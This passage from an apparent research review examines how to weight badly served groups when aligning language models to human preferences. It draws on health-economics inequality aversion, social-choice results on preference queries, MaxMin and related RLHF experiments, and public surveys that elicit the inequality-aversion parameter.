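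| Measure of lifetime health | Most deprived | Least deprived | Weight at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 66.37 | 77.63 | 4.79 |
| Years without disability | 53.36 | 69.36 | about 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.43 | 69.96 | 21.69 |

Every row uses the same people, deaths and inequality aversion. Unlike quality-adjusted years, the other two measures count a year as either 1 or 0. The count of years without disability therefore treats a year with a limiting illness the same as a year lost to death. Illness is more common in deprived areas, so this widens the gap between them and other areas. At ε = 1, the three weights all lie between 1.17 and 1.36, but at a high ε, moderate differences in measurement lead to large differences in priorities.

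Skarda and colleagues suggest replacing the 1 and the 0 with the average quality of life that people in each state report, and subtracting a little more from the unhealthy state because illness is a heavier burden in deprived areas. They can make this correction because they have a finer measure to compare against, which chatbot developers usually lack. The survey that produced the English ε also referred to one measure of health, so anyone who switches to another should ask the public again.

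### One comparison per person, or two

The form of the questions explains the lack of a common zero. It also leads to a second limitation, which concerns how many questions each person answers. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can learn by asking each member of a large population very few questions. They represent each prompt and response together as a list of d numbers, φ, as language models do internally. Each number describes a feature, and each person has a type, θ, which lists how much they care about each of the d features. The person's utility from a response is the dot product θ · φ.

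The analysis also assumes that all types have the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anybody else. It assumes that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, meaning any mix of features. Finally, it assumes that people answer without error, though the results for two or more comparisons extend to noisy answers.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Suppose the developer chooses the direction of each comparison at random. Each person favours the directions within 90 degrees of their type. When we average these directions, the parts perpendicular to the type cancel, so the result points along the type. Its length is the same for every person, so averaging over many people gives a fixed multiple of the average type. The average utility of a response is the average type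 multiplied by φ, so the developer can use this multiple to find the response with the highest average utility. The number of people required grows only in proportion to d.

One comparison per person cannot reveal how utility is spread across people. Suppose a chatbot that can answer formally or informally serves two populations. In the divided population, half the people strongly prefer formal answers and the other half strongly prefer informal ones. In the indifferent population, nobody cares about tone, so people choose based on other small features of the text. If the developer asks each person to choose between one formal and one informal answer, both populations split evenly. Formal answers have the same average utility in both, but in the divided population they leave half the people badly served.

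Asking each person a second question distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. In the divided population, someone who picks the formal answer to one prompt will pick it for another too, while in the indifferent population the second choice matches the first only half the time. The agreement between each person's answers therefore shows the spread of preferences, which can't be seen in the overall percentages. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify this spread and, more surprisingly, the whole distribution of types. Measuring the spread takes hardly more people than measuring the average, but finer details need much more data. For the third moment, the next feature of the distribution, their bound on the number of people grows with the eleventh power of d if each person answers two questions, and with the square of d if each answers three.

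A single graded comparison can replace the pair. The developer asks whether a person prefers one response to another by more than some threshold, and for almost any threshold the answers again identify the whole distribution. This requires everyone to apply the same threshold, so "much better" must mean the same thing to each person. Ge and colleagues leave open how many people the developer would need to ask.

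With this information, a developer can maximise average utility minus a penalty for its standard deviation, or approximate Nash welfare if all utilities lie in a known range above zero. However, the model also assumes that everybody is equally well off with a response whose features are all zero. Comparisons cannot test this assumption because they depend only on differences between responses. In the divided population, suppose a neutral answer is at 0 on a scale of formality and a formal answer is at 1. Half the people then get a utility of 1 from the formal answer and half get −1, while everyone gets 0 from the neutral one, so the neutral answer looks more equal. If the formal answer is relabelled as 0 and the neutral one as −1, nobody's choices change, but the formal answer now looks more equal. A second question per annotator therefore reveals how people's gains and losses are spread,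 but determining who is worse off also requires the assumption of a common zero.

If the developer already knows who belongs to which group, it may not need a second comparison from each person. It can apply the result for one comparison to each group separately to learn the group's average utility, which is all that an equally distributed equivalent (EDE) across groups uses, provided the groups' utilities share a common zero. A second comparison matters for inequality within groups and for groups that nobody has labeled. It helps only if the developer can tell that the same person gave both answers, and Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically do not keep annotators' identifiers.

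### How much total welfare can be lost

The claim that one comparison per person can maximise total welfare seems to contradict Halpern and colleagues, who explain that choices do not generally reveal even which of two responses has the higher total. Responses A and B in the benefit-appeal example had this problem.

A method's distortion measures how much welfare it could lose. To calculate it, researchers divide the highest total welfare any policy could achieve by the total the method's policy achieves, then take the largest value of this ratio across all utilities that could have produced the observed choices. A distortion of 2 means that the method might obtain only half the available welfare. The usual analysis puts every person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes Bradley–Terry choices with a consistency η, so that a person picks the better of two responses with probability σ(η ×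 difference in utility).

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang found that for large η no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when each person makes one comparison. Standard reward learning does worse. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion grows at least in proportion to η and possibly as fast as η². A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the exact limit as

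(η/2) × (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1)

This is 1.08 for η = 1, about 2.5 for η = 5 and about 5 for η = 10. Inconsistent choices are more informative than consistent ones, because the percentages contain some information about the intensity of preferences only when people sometimes make mistakes.

Ge and colleagues also assume that people never make mistakes, yet they can recover total utility because they let the developer ask about much more than A and B. The distortion results concern a fixed list of responses, and a person's utility for each one can be any number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the others. In the linear model, the developer can also ask other people whether they would still prefer B if it were twice as long or less friendly in tone. People who care strongly about plain words keep choosing B, and people who care only slightly switch to A. Assuming that all type vectors have the same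 length makes these trade-offs comparable between people. The two results are consistent, and which one is the better guide depends on whether people's tastes follow a simple pattern across many questions. Some such pattern is plausible for a model that answers millions of different prompts, but the equal-length assumption seems to have been made for convenience.

Aouad and colleagues assume instead that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then always chooses the option with the higher average utility. But this assumption rules out cases where a majority weakly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other, which are the cases where an equity weight would matter most.

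Distortion can also be bounded for each group. Brodkey and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and can give different groups different responses. As the data grow, it achieves the limit above for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate choices for training and then to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The guarantee is relative to the best each group could have had from a single policy. Two groups could both have a distortion of 1 while one had a welfare of 0.9 and the other 0.3, so a developer cannot use the guarantee to decide which group should have priority.

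### Anchors for a common scale

A developer who wants indirect weights needs something from outside the comparisons to fix the zero and the unit. Each choice gives "worse off" a different meaning.

The easiest anchor to obtain is a baseline model. If everyone's utility from the baseline counts as zero, the utility of a new response is its lead over the baseline, which Bradley–Terry data can estimate. Aouad and colleagues use a similar convention, giving one "outside option" a utility of zero for everybody. "Worse off" then means having gained less from the change. Suppose a new model raises strong readers' success from 85 per cent to 90 and weak readers' from 30 to 40. The strong readers have gained less, so they get the larger weight, even though the model serves them far better. Some groups may also lose, which makes their utility negative, and Atkinson's formula cannot handle negative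 numbers at high values of ε. Using "no chatbot at all" as the baseline is only a partial improvement. A user who could telephone a lawyer gains little from a chatbot's advice about an appeal, and so would count as badly off.

Ratings ask people directly how good a response is, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and make "worse off" mean less satisfied by one's own account. The scale nominally has a zero and a unit, but people may not share them, since one person's 7 may be another's 9. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require everyone to report utilities within fixed limits, and add that this does not make the reports comparable. One could rescale the ratings so that each person's best response scores 1 and their worst scores 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection to this with food. It is not obviously fair to treat a modest person on a cheap diet as just as well off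 as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Ratings are still useful for checking whether a group's scores are improving, but a weight that raises a ratio of ratings to the power of 10.95 would mostly amplify differences in how people use the scale.

Another approach is to measure everyone's preferences in a unit such as the number of minutes a person would wait for the better response. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) works out when a group's preferences can share such a unit. A shared unit fixes each person's utility up to an added constant, so it supports sums but not maximin or the Atkinson formula. Different units can also lead to different social rankings. For example, a poor user's preference for a clear answer may look weak when measured in money but stronger than a rich user's when measured in minutes.

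Response times can be recorded without extra work from annotators, and people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on this signal. Because annotators differ in speed, it compares times only within a similar context, such as one annotator's own choices. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But response times cannot establish who is worse off. Strengths that are comparable only within one person are the kind of information that Sen showed to be insufficient, and if a developer compared times between people, slow readers would appear not to care much about the answers.

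Task success is the most promising of these anchors. It is measured as the share of attempts that succeed, so zero means that nobody completes the task, and users' standards or reading speed do not distort it. On this measure, being worse off means failing more often at what one set out to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing resources and what people are able to do is morally less troublesome than comparing satisfied desires. However, many requests have no clear outcome, and completing a benefit appeal is worth more than completing a crossword.

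Task success also has the same problem as healthy years, because it usually counts an attempt as either 1 or 0. If strong readers succeed 90 per cent of the time and weak readers 30 per cent, an ε of 10.95 gives a weight of about 168,000. If the failed appeals were half right and earned half a point each, the groups would score 95 and 65, and the weight would fall to about 64. A developer using this anchor should therefore give credit for partial success and elicit ε for that scale.

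People who see the same evidence may still disagree about who is worse off. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asks how to merge these judgements into one. If the judgements have a common zero, mild conditions lead to multiplying the judges' figures together, each raised to some power. For example, if one judge thought a group was twice as well off as another and a second judge thought it was eight times as well off, they could settle on four times. If the judgements compare only levels and differences, the same conditions leave no way to combine them, so one judge's view has to prevail.

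## Experiments that train models with priority for badly served groups

Researchers who train models to favour badly served groups have mostly given each group its own reward model, treated the scores as comparable without establishing a common scale, and favoured whichever group scores lowest. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later researchers usually use as their baseline.

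### Training for the lowest-scoring group

Developers often don't know which group each annotator belongs to, so MaxMin first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that makes their recorded choices most probable. It then refits each model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires several choices from each annotator, and developers must choose the number of groups in advance.

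Training the policy then follows the maximin rule. At every step, the algorithm calculates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest, so the group it favours can change from one step to the next. Since the learned scores have no common zero, adding a constant to one group's reward model could change which group counts as lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80 per cent of people wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training with a single pooled reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about tone, so a short, positive review suited everyone.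 The experiment therefore could not show what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play annotators with different tastes. The researchers fitted a single reward model to mixtures of two groups and measured how often it picked the response that each group preferred:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
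|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Here the tastes stay the same and only the groups' proportions change, whereas in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation all the groups were the same size. Most of the damage happens by the time one group is twice the size of the other. At that point, the reward model already does slightly worse for the minority than a coin toss would.

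The researchers then trained policies and asked GPT-4 how often each one's answers beat those of the original model. They did this for three pairs of tastes. Each cell gives the win rates for groups A and B, and B is the minority in the last column:

| Pair of tastes | MaxMin | Pooled reward, 1 to 1 | Pooled reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
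| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Comparing MaxMin with the last column overstates its benefit because, according to the paper, its two reward models were learned from equal numbers of annotators. Compared with a pooled model trained on the same even split, MaxMin gains 2 to 8 points for group B and one or two for group A. These gains could be noise, because with only 50 test prompts a win rate would typically move by about 7 points by chance alone, although all six gains go in the same direction. If they are real, they again come from finding better compromises, not from making the better-served group worse off.

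### When a badly served group supplies little data

A small group may be badly served partly because developers have little data from it, and splitting the data evenly between groups hides this problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. As the minority's share of the data fell, MaxMin's reviews suited the minority less. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once its share reached about 20 per cent.

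This happens because MaxMin learns the minority's reward model from the minority's comparisons alone, and the bound on that model's error shrinks only with the square root of their number. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1 per cent minority supplies 100, so the bound is about ten times as large as with the whole dataset. At 5 per cent it is about 4.5 times as large, and at 20 per cent about 2.2 times. A small number of comparisons also covers only a few of the ways in which responses can differ, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the others. Raising the minority's weight does not help, because it optimises the policy more strongly for a faulty reward.

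Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, SharedRep, pools data across groups to learn what they have in common. Suppose a reward depends on 768 features of a response. MaxMin has to estimate 768 numbers for the minority from the minority's data alone. SharedRep describes every group's reward as a mixture of a few traits. It learns from everyone's comparisons how the traits depend on the features, and needs the minority's comparisons only to estimate how much the minority cares about each trait. With two traits, it estimates two numbers for the minority instead of 768. The error bound then depends on the size of the whole dataset.

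They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted texts that were short but above all positive. In mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations in a Socratic style. The table shows how often the minority's simulated scores favoured each method's response over one from a policy trained on the true rewards, so 50 per cent would mean that the method did equally well:

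| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20 per cent is the 20.4 percentage point difference in mathematics with a 5 per cent minority. With minorities of 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin did better on the same task. A possible reason is that the 16 shared traits used for mathematics could not express everything the minority wanted, and this became the main limitation once the group had enough data of its own. MaxMin also did much better in mathematics with a 1 per cent minority than with 5 per cent, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Sharing features looks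 useful for very small groups but may not help larger ones.

Another drawback of maximin is that the algorithm must identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to do this. The number grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how clearly that group stands out, so halving the measure multiplies the number by 16. A moderate ε avoids much of this difficulty because two groups at nearly the same level get nearly the same weight, so it hardly matters which is lower.

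### Rules between the average and the minimum

There has been more theory than experiment on moderate values of ε. As Xiong and Singh describe it, the method in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* learns a reward model for each party, combines the rewards with a power mean, such as Nash welfare, and trains a policy on the result. Each new exponent requires training the policy again, so trying several while the public or a regulator debates the choice of ε takes a lot of training. Xiong and Singh's own procedure, which optimizes a power mean through a series of weighted sums, needs almost no further training once each reward has a good policy.

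They also extend the procedure to groups that disagree about how to balance qualities such as harmlessness and humour. Each group has its own weights on the qualities and its own exponent, and the developer sets a target for each group. The procedure then searches for a policy that meets all the targets, or minimises a combined measure of the shortfalls. The theory assumes that a known baseline policy earns the same average reward on every quality, which gives the scores a common reference point. Like the baseline anchor, this assumption treats everybody as equally well off at the start.

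The results that compare groups side by side come mainly from federated training, in which each group keeps its preference data on its own computers. A central server sends out the model's answers, each group scores them and returns only the scores, and the server combines the scores into one reward. This protects privacy and gives the developer the separate scores that equity weights require.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares four ways of combining scores from different groups. Each country in an international opinion survey counted as a group. A model with about two billion parameters was given a question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and ranked the possible answers by how popular they would be with a typical group. Each country's score measured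 how well the model's ranking matched that country's own. The model gave one ranking for all countries, so it had to compromise between them.

The same researchers later developed the method into *APPA* and tested it on three models, using a second survey that divides Americans by income, education, religion and other characteristics. Both papers compare the plain average and the minimum with adaptive weights, which rise for groups that have scored badly so far. The table gives results for two of the ranking tasks. A score of 1 would mean that the model ranked every answer correctly for that group.

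| Groups and model | Rule used in training | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | Minimum | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive weights | 0.499 | 0.285 |

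In the country experiment, adaptive weights gave the highest average score, and the plain average gave the highest score for the worst-served country. (Srewa and colleagues describe 0.61 as the worst-group score under adaptive weights, but their table lists it as the average.) Training on the minimum gave the lowest result on both measures, even though it is meant to raise the worst score. One likely reason is that the researchers take the minimum separately for each question, so a different country can set the reward each time and the policy learns nothing from the other countries' scores. The rule that best describes a developer's goal may therefore be a poor training signal.

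The maximum rule rewards the model according to the country that likes an answer best, and no moral theory supports it. Yet when the researchers trained with a different measure of ranking quality, this rule gave the worst-served country a higher score than any other rule did, 0.44 compared with 0.40 to 0.42. That would be unlikely if the countries wanted very different things. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

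*APPA* reports better results for adaptive weights. When the task was to predict how opinion would split across the answers, they gave both the highest average and the highest worst-country score in all three models. With Gemma, the scores were 0.861 and 0.843, a gap of only 0.018, which leaves little inequality for any rule to reduce. Adaptive weights improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent over plain averaging. One exception was on the American survey, where training the smallest model on the minimum gave a higher average (0.823) than adaptive weights (0.780).

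The adaptive weights resemble one of the health economists' formulas. Each group's weight is proportional to exp(10 × (1 − recent average score)), so the ratio between two groups' weights is

exp(10 × (higher score − lower score))

This is Kolm's weight ratio with α = 10. A group at 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group at 0.8. The server then takes the logarithm of the average of exp(weight × reward), which raises the effective ratio to about 3.7 if there are only two groups. If two groups have equal weights, this last step slightly favours rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 over rewards of 0.7 and 0.7, so all the priority for the worse served comes from the weights. The researchers chose 10 as a technical setting, and a member of the public asked about inequality might have chosen a very different number.

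### Deciding whose preferences to ask about

Ding and colleagues apply priority earlier, when a developer decides which preference labels to buy. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, multiplies a direct weight by an indirect one, as the Dutch health formula does. The parameter γ sets the direct weight on a chosen group. The curvature parameter ρ (−5 in the main setting, equivalent to ε = 6) sets the indirect weight, which gives priority to people whose preferences the data represent badly.

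Utility in this method measures the quality of a person's labels and does not directly measure how well a chatbot serves them. A small model predicts each person's choices from a written profile, and utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance to a response that the person prefers, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. If the person prefers the other response, it is 0.7², or 0.49. Buying the true label reduces the error to zero, so somebody with a full set of true labels has the highest possible utility, even if the trained model serves them badly.

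The developer cannot see these errors before paying for the labels, so three larger models help to estimate them. Suppose the small model gives response A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, and the larger models give it 30 per cent on average. The expected squared error is

0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57

If the larger models had also given 90 per cent, the figure would be only 0.09, and the label would be a poor use of the budget. Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest weighted improvement, maximises estimated welfare for the whole budget. This works because a label bought for one person does not change anyone else's utility, and each further label for the same person adds less than the one before.

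Two other theorems describe what the direct weights can achieve. The first shows that if the budget is large enough to give every group some minimum quality of labels, some set of direct weights will meet all the minimums without any curvature. The second shows that if a single allocation is best for the worst-represented person, the method will choose it whatever the direct weights are once ρ is sufficiently negative, because a ratio of utilities raised to a high enough power outweighs any fixed multiplier. A developer who wanted one weight for poverty and another for poor service would therefore have to keep ε moderate, or the weight for poverty would have no effect.

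In the experiments on simulated people, called personas, the researchers drew a tenth of them at random as the chosen group and bought true labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. Label quality in the African collection, as a percentage, was as follows:

| How the labels were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Chosen tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
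| By estimated error, no priority (γ = 1, ρ = 1) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By estimated error, both priorities (γ = 2, ρ = −5) | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Adding both priorities raised the chosen group by 4 points and barely lowered the average. The worst-represented tenth scored slightly lower than with no priority, and the same happened in two of the other three main collections. At these settings, the curvature only partly made up for the labels that the direct weight diverted to the chosen group. Buying informative labels helped the worst-represented tenth far more, raising it 5.7 points over random selection.

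Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the purchased labels, using the small model's guesses for the remaining comparisons, and tested how well the policies predicted new choices. They compared these policies with one trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. With both priorities switched on, true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the difference in average accuracy between those two. An existing method for choosing labels recovered 50 to 59 per cent. The new method substantially reduces labelling costs, but most of the saving comes from choosing labels well rather than from the equity weights.

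Changing the weights made almost no difference to accuracy after training. In the two collections where the researchers compared four combinations of γ and ρ, no measure of accuracy varied by more than 0.13 points for the personas in the training data, even for the chosen group, whose labels had improved by several points. Switching from random selection to this method improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points in the same collections. One model learns from everyone's labels, so better labels for one persona probably also improve the model's predictions for similar personas, which would weaken the effect of any priority in the data.

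A small exercise with human raters also supports the method's choice of labels. Thirteen people ranked responses from four policies in 96 selected cases. On average, they ranked the method about equal to training on all the true labels and clearly ahead of random selection, although they ranked training on all the labels first more often (38 per cent against 27). They judged whether responses suited a written profile rather than their own preferences.

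### What simulated groups can show

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, which they never know with real users. They can calculate exactly how far a method falls short of it, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, and they can change one thing at a time. Two findings should carry over to real people because they follow from the amount of data and not from anyone's particular tastes: small groups get unreliable reward models, and a pooled reward model follows the larger of two opposed groups.

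Simulations are much less informative about how much would be lost by giving badly served groups priority, because the researchers decide how far the groups conflict. In the first MaxMin experiment, the groups did not conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues made both groups of review readers prefer short texts, and their method exploits such overlaps. Members of real groups also disagree with one another, and many people belong to several groups.

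The evaluations may also be circular. In the larger MaxMin experiment, GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the final answers, so a policy could win by matching GPT-4's predictions of what a group likes. Similarly, in the federated experiments, a small model predicts each group's opinions from a few survey answers, and those predictions are used both for training and for scoring the results.

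Most of these simulated groups differ in taste rather than advantage. A person who likes short film reviews is not worse off in life than one who likes cheerful ones. The American survey in *APPA* does include income and education, and its results illustrate the difference between being badly served by a model and being disadvantaged in life. Among eight groups that the researchers examined in detail with Gemma, men had the lowest score after training with adaptive weights, below people who had not finished high school. A weight based only on how well the model served each group would therefore have given priority to men.

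### A test with real participants

DeepMind's 2022 study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, avoided several of these problems because the participants gave their own opinions and judged the results themselves. More than 3,200 people in the United Kingdom took part, in groups of four or five. Each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each draft, a welfare function combined the predictions, and the participants rated the winning statement on a seven-point scale.

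On questions that divided a group, choosing a draft by the average produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent when the same language model offered drafts without the selection step. The statements also reflected the opinions of the particular people in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions, those participants' agreement was about half a point lower than the others'.

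In a separate experiment, the researchers selected statements by one of three welfare functions (the average, the minimum or Nash welfare) and compared the participants' ratings. None of the functions showed an advantage on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only statistically significant difference was that the least satisfied participants rated statements selected by the average higher than those selected by the minimum, the opposite of what selecting by the minimum was meant to achieve.

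The researchers think all three rules tended to favour the same statements because even the average already helped the strongest dissenters. The rating scale may have contributed, since a rating of 6 out of 7 can rise by only one point while a rating of 2 can rise by five, so winning over a dissenter is often the easiest way to raise the average. In the main evaluation, everyone in the group was also on the same side from the start for about half the questions, which left little room for the rules to favour different statements.

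Prediction errors could explain why choosing statements by the minimum did worse than choosing them by the average, even when judged by the minimum. The minimum depends on a single participant's predicted score, so one bad prediction can decide which statement is chosen, whereas errors partly cancel in an average. A high ε could cause the same problem because it puts most of the weight on the person or group with the lowest score.

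The choice of welfare function can matter more when the candidates are more varied. All 16 drafts came from a model trained to write consensus statements, which probably produced few that four people would love and the fifth would hate. Policies P, Q and R differed much more, and there the choice of ε changed the winner. A developer can check which situation applies by taking the candidate responses for a sample of real requests and counting how often changing ε changes the selected response. If it rarely does, even a very precise survey of the public's aversion to inequality would change little of what the chatbot writes.

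## Surveys that ask the public how much inequality matters

If the value of ε affects which responses a model gives, somebody has to choose it. Health economists usually ask the public, and most of the values they use come from a type of questionnaire called the benefit trade-off. Respondents choose between two health programmes, imagining that the government can afford only one. Researchers infer ε from the point at which each respondent stops choosing the more equal programme.

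### Seven choices between two programmes

In the English version, respondents learn that the richest fifth of people can expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Programme A always adds seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B adds three years for the richest, and its gain for the poorest starts at eight years and shrinks by a year with each new choice. Each time, respondents pick A, pick B or say the two are equally good.

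| Choice | B's gain for the poorest | Total gain with B (A: 10) | Gap left by B (A: 16) | ε if A and B seem equally good | Weight on the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 7 | −1.42 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3.86 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7.43 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 | infinite | infinite |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 13 | none | none |

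All gains and gaps are in years. The total is the sum of the average person's gain in each of the two groups. The weight is how much a small gain for the poorest fifth counts relative to the same gain for the richest fifth.

In the first choice, B produces more health than A and a smaller gap, so only someone who wants to favour the rich has a reason to pick A. In the second, the totals are equal, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. From the third choice on, B produces less total health than A. By the fifth, the richest fifth give up four years so that the poorest can have one more. In the sixth, the poorest gain three years either way and B only gives the richest less, which is the levelling down that Parfit described. In the seventh, both groups do worse with B than with A.

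Researchers label respondents by when they switch from B to A. Those who prefer A in either of the first two choices are "pro-rich", and those who are indifferent in the second and then choose A are "health maximisers". "Weighted prioritarians" switch later, but no later than the sixth choice. "Maximin" respondents are indifferent in the sixth choice, and "egalitarians" still choose B there.

Robson and colleagues weighted the English survey's 244 usable sets of answers to match the population. About 51 per cent of respondents were weighted prioritarians, 27 per cent egalitarians and 15.6 per cent pro-rich. Only 2.9 per cent were health maximisers, the group whose values match standard cost-effectiveness analysis. Altogether, 81.5 per cent would give up some total health to reduce inequality.

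### From a switching point to ε

The median English respondent chose B five times and then A twice. The researchers assume that such a person would be indifferent halfway between the fifth and sixth choices, where B gives the poorest 3.5 years. Programme A leaves the two groups at 81 and 65 years, and this version of B would leave them at 77 and 65.5. With Atkinson's formula, the two outcomes are equally good when

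81^(1−ε) + 65^(1−ε) = 77^(1−ε) + 65.5^(1−ε)

The equation can't easily be rearranged to give ε, so a computer tries different values. At ε = 5, A has the higher equally distributed equivalent, 70.9 years against 70.1. At ε = 15, B's is higher, 68.3 years against 68.1. The two are equal at ε = 10.95, the published value.

The assumption about the halfway point matters a great deal. Someone who switches between the fifth and sixth choices could be indifferent at any gain between three and four years, so the answers only show that ε is above 7.43. An indifference point of 3.75 years would give a weight of about 5 on the poorest fifth, and one of 3.25 years would give about 13. The English study reports a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from 10.95 to 10.95. That interval reflects how firmly the median sits in one answer category and ignores the uncertainty within that category.

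The published weight of 6.95 is the largest finite weight this questionnaire can record. A safer claim is that the median respondent gave the poorest fifth a weight of at least 3.7.

The researchers report a median, which requires only that the answers can be ordered, because they cannot calculate a mean. Maximin answers imply an infinite ε, and egalitarian answers fit no value of ε, since under Atkinson's formula a loss to one group is never an improvement when nobody gains.

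### Results from other countries

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) report a survey of 965 Americans aged 18 to 69 in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*. They had no direct data on Americans' lifetime health by income when they designed it, so they estimated 58 healthy years for the poorest fifth and 72 for the richest. Of the 440 people who answered consistently, 40.9 per cent were egalitarians, 32.7 per cent were pro-rich and 20.7 per cent were weighted prioritarians. The median ε was 9.1.

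Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, screened people more intensively, requiring them to read a bar chart correctly, watch a tutorial and pass a two-question quiz. The survey described the groups by several signs of social vulnerability rather than by income alone, with 59 healthy years for the worse-off fifth and 69 for the better-off. Of the 2,064 people who finished, 1,290 gave usable answers. About 88 per cent would give up some total health to reduce inequality, 9.3 per cent favoured the better-off group, and the median ε was 12.12.

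Robson and colleagues recruited 1,101 adults for the Dutch survey in June 2025 from a panel based on the population register. Participants made the seven choices twice, first for anonymous groups called H and L and then for the richest and poorest fifths. Quality checks left 472 people. Nearly nine in ten would give up some total health, but the median respondent switched one choice earlier than in England. The median ε was 5.36 in both versions, which gives a weight of 2.6.

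*Inequality Aversion in Health* (Horn, Norheim and Barra, 2025) reports a median ε of 3.52, based on 946 retained responses to a survey in Norway that used anonymous groups.

An earlier English value is much higher than any of these. In 2011, Dolan and Tsuchiya published an ε of 28.9 from interviews with 130 people in York, who compared unskilled workers with a life expectancy of 73 and professionals with one of 78. Robson and colleagues suggest three reasons why their value was lower. They showed respondents a video that encouraged slower thinking, surveyed them online rather than face to face, and used whole-year steps instead of the York survey's half-year steps, which can capture more extreme views.

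The size of the health gap that each survey described explains a large part of the difference as well:

| Survey | Years for the worse-off and better-off groups | Median ε | Weight on the worse off at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 73 and 78 | 28.9 | 6.8 |
| England | 62 and 74 | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| US, light screening | 58 and 72 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| US, intensive screening | 59 and 69 | 12.12 | 6.7 |
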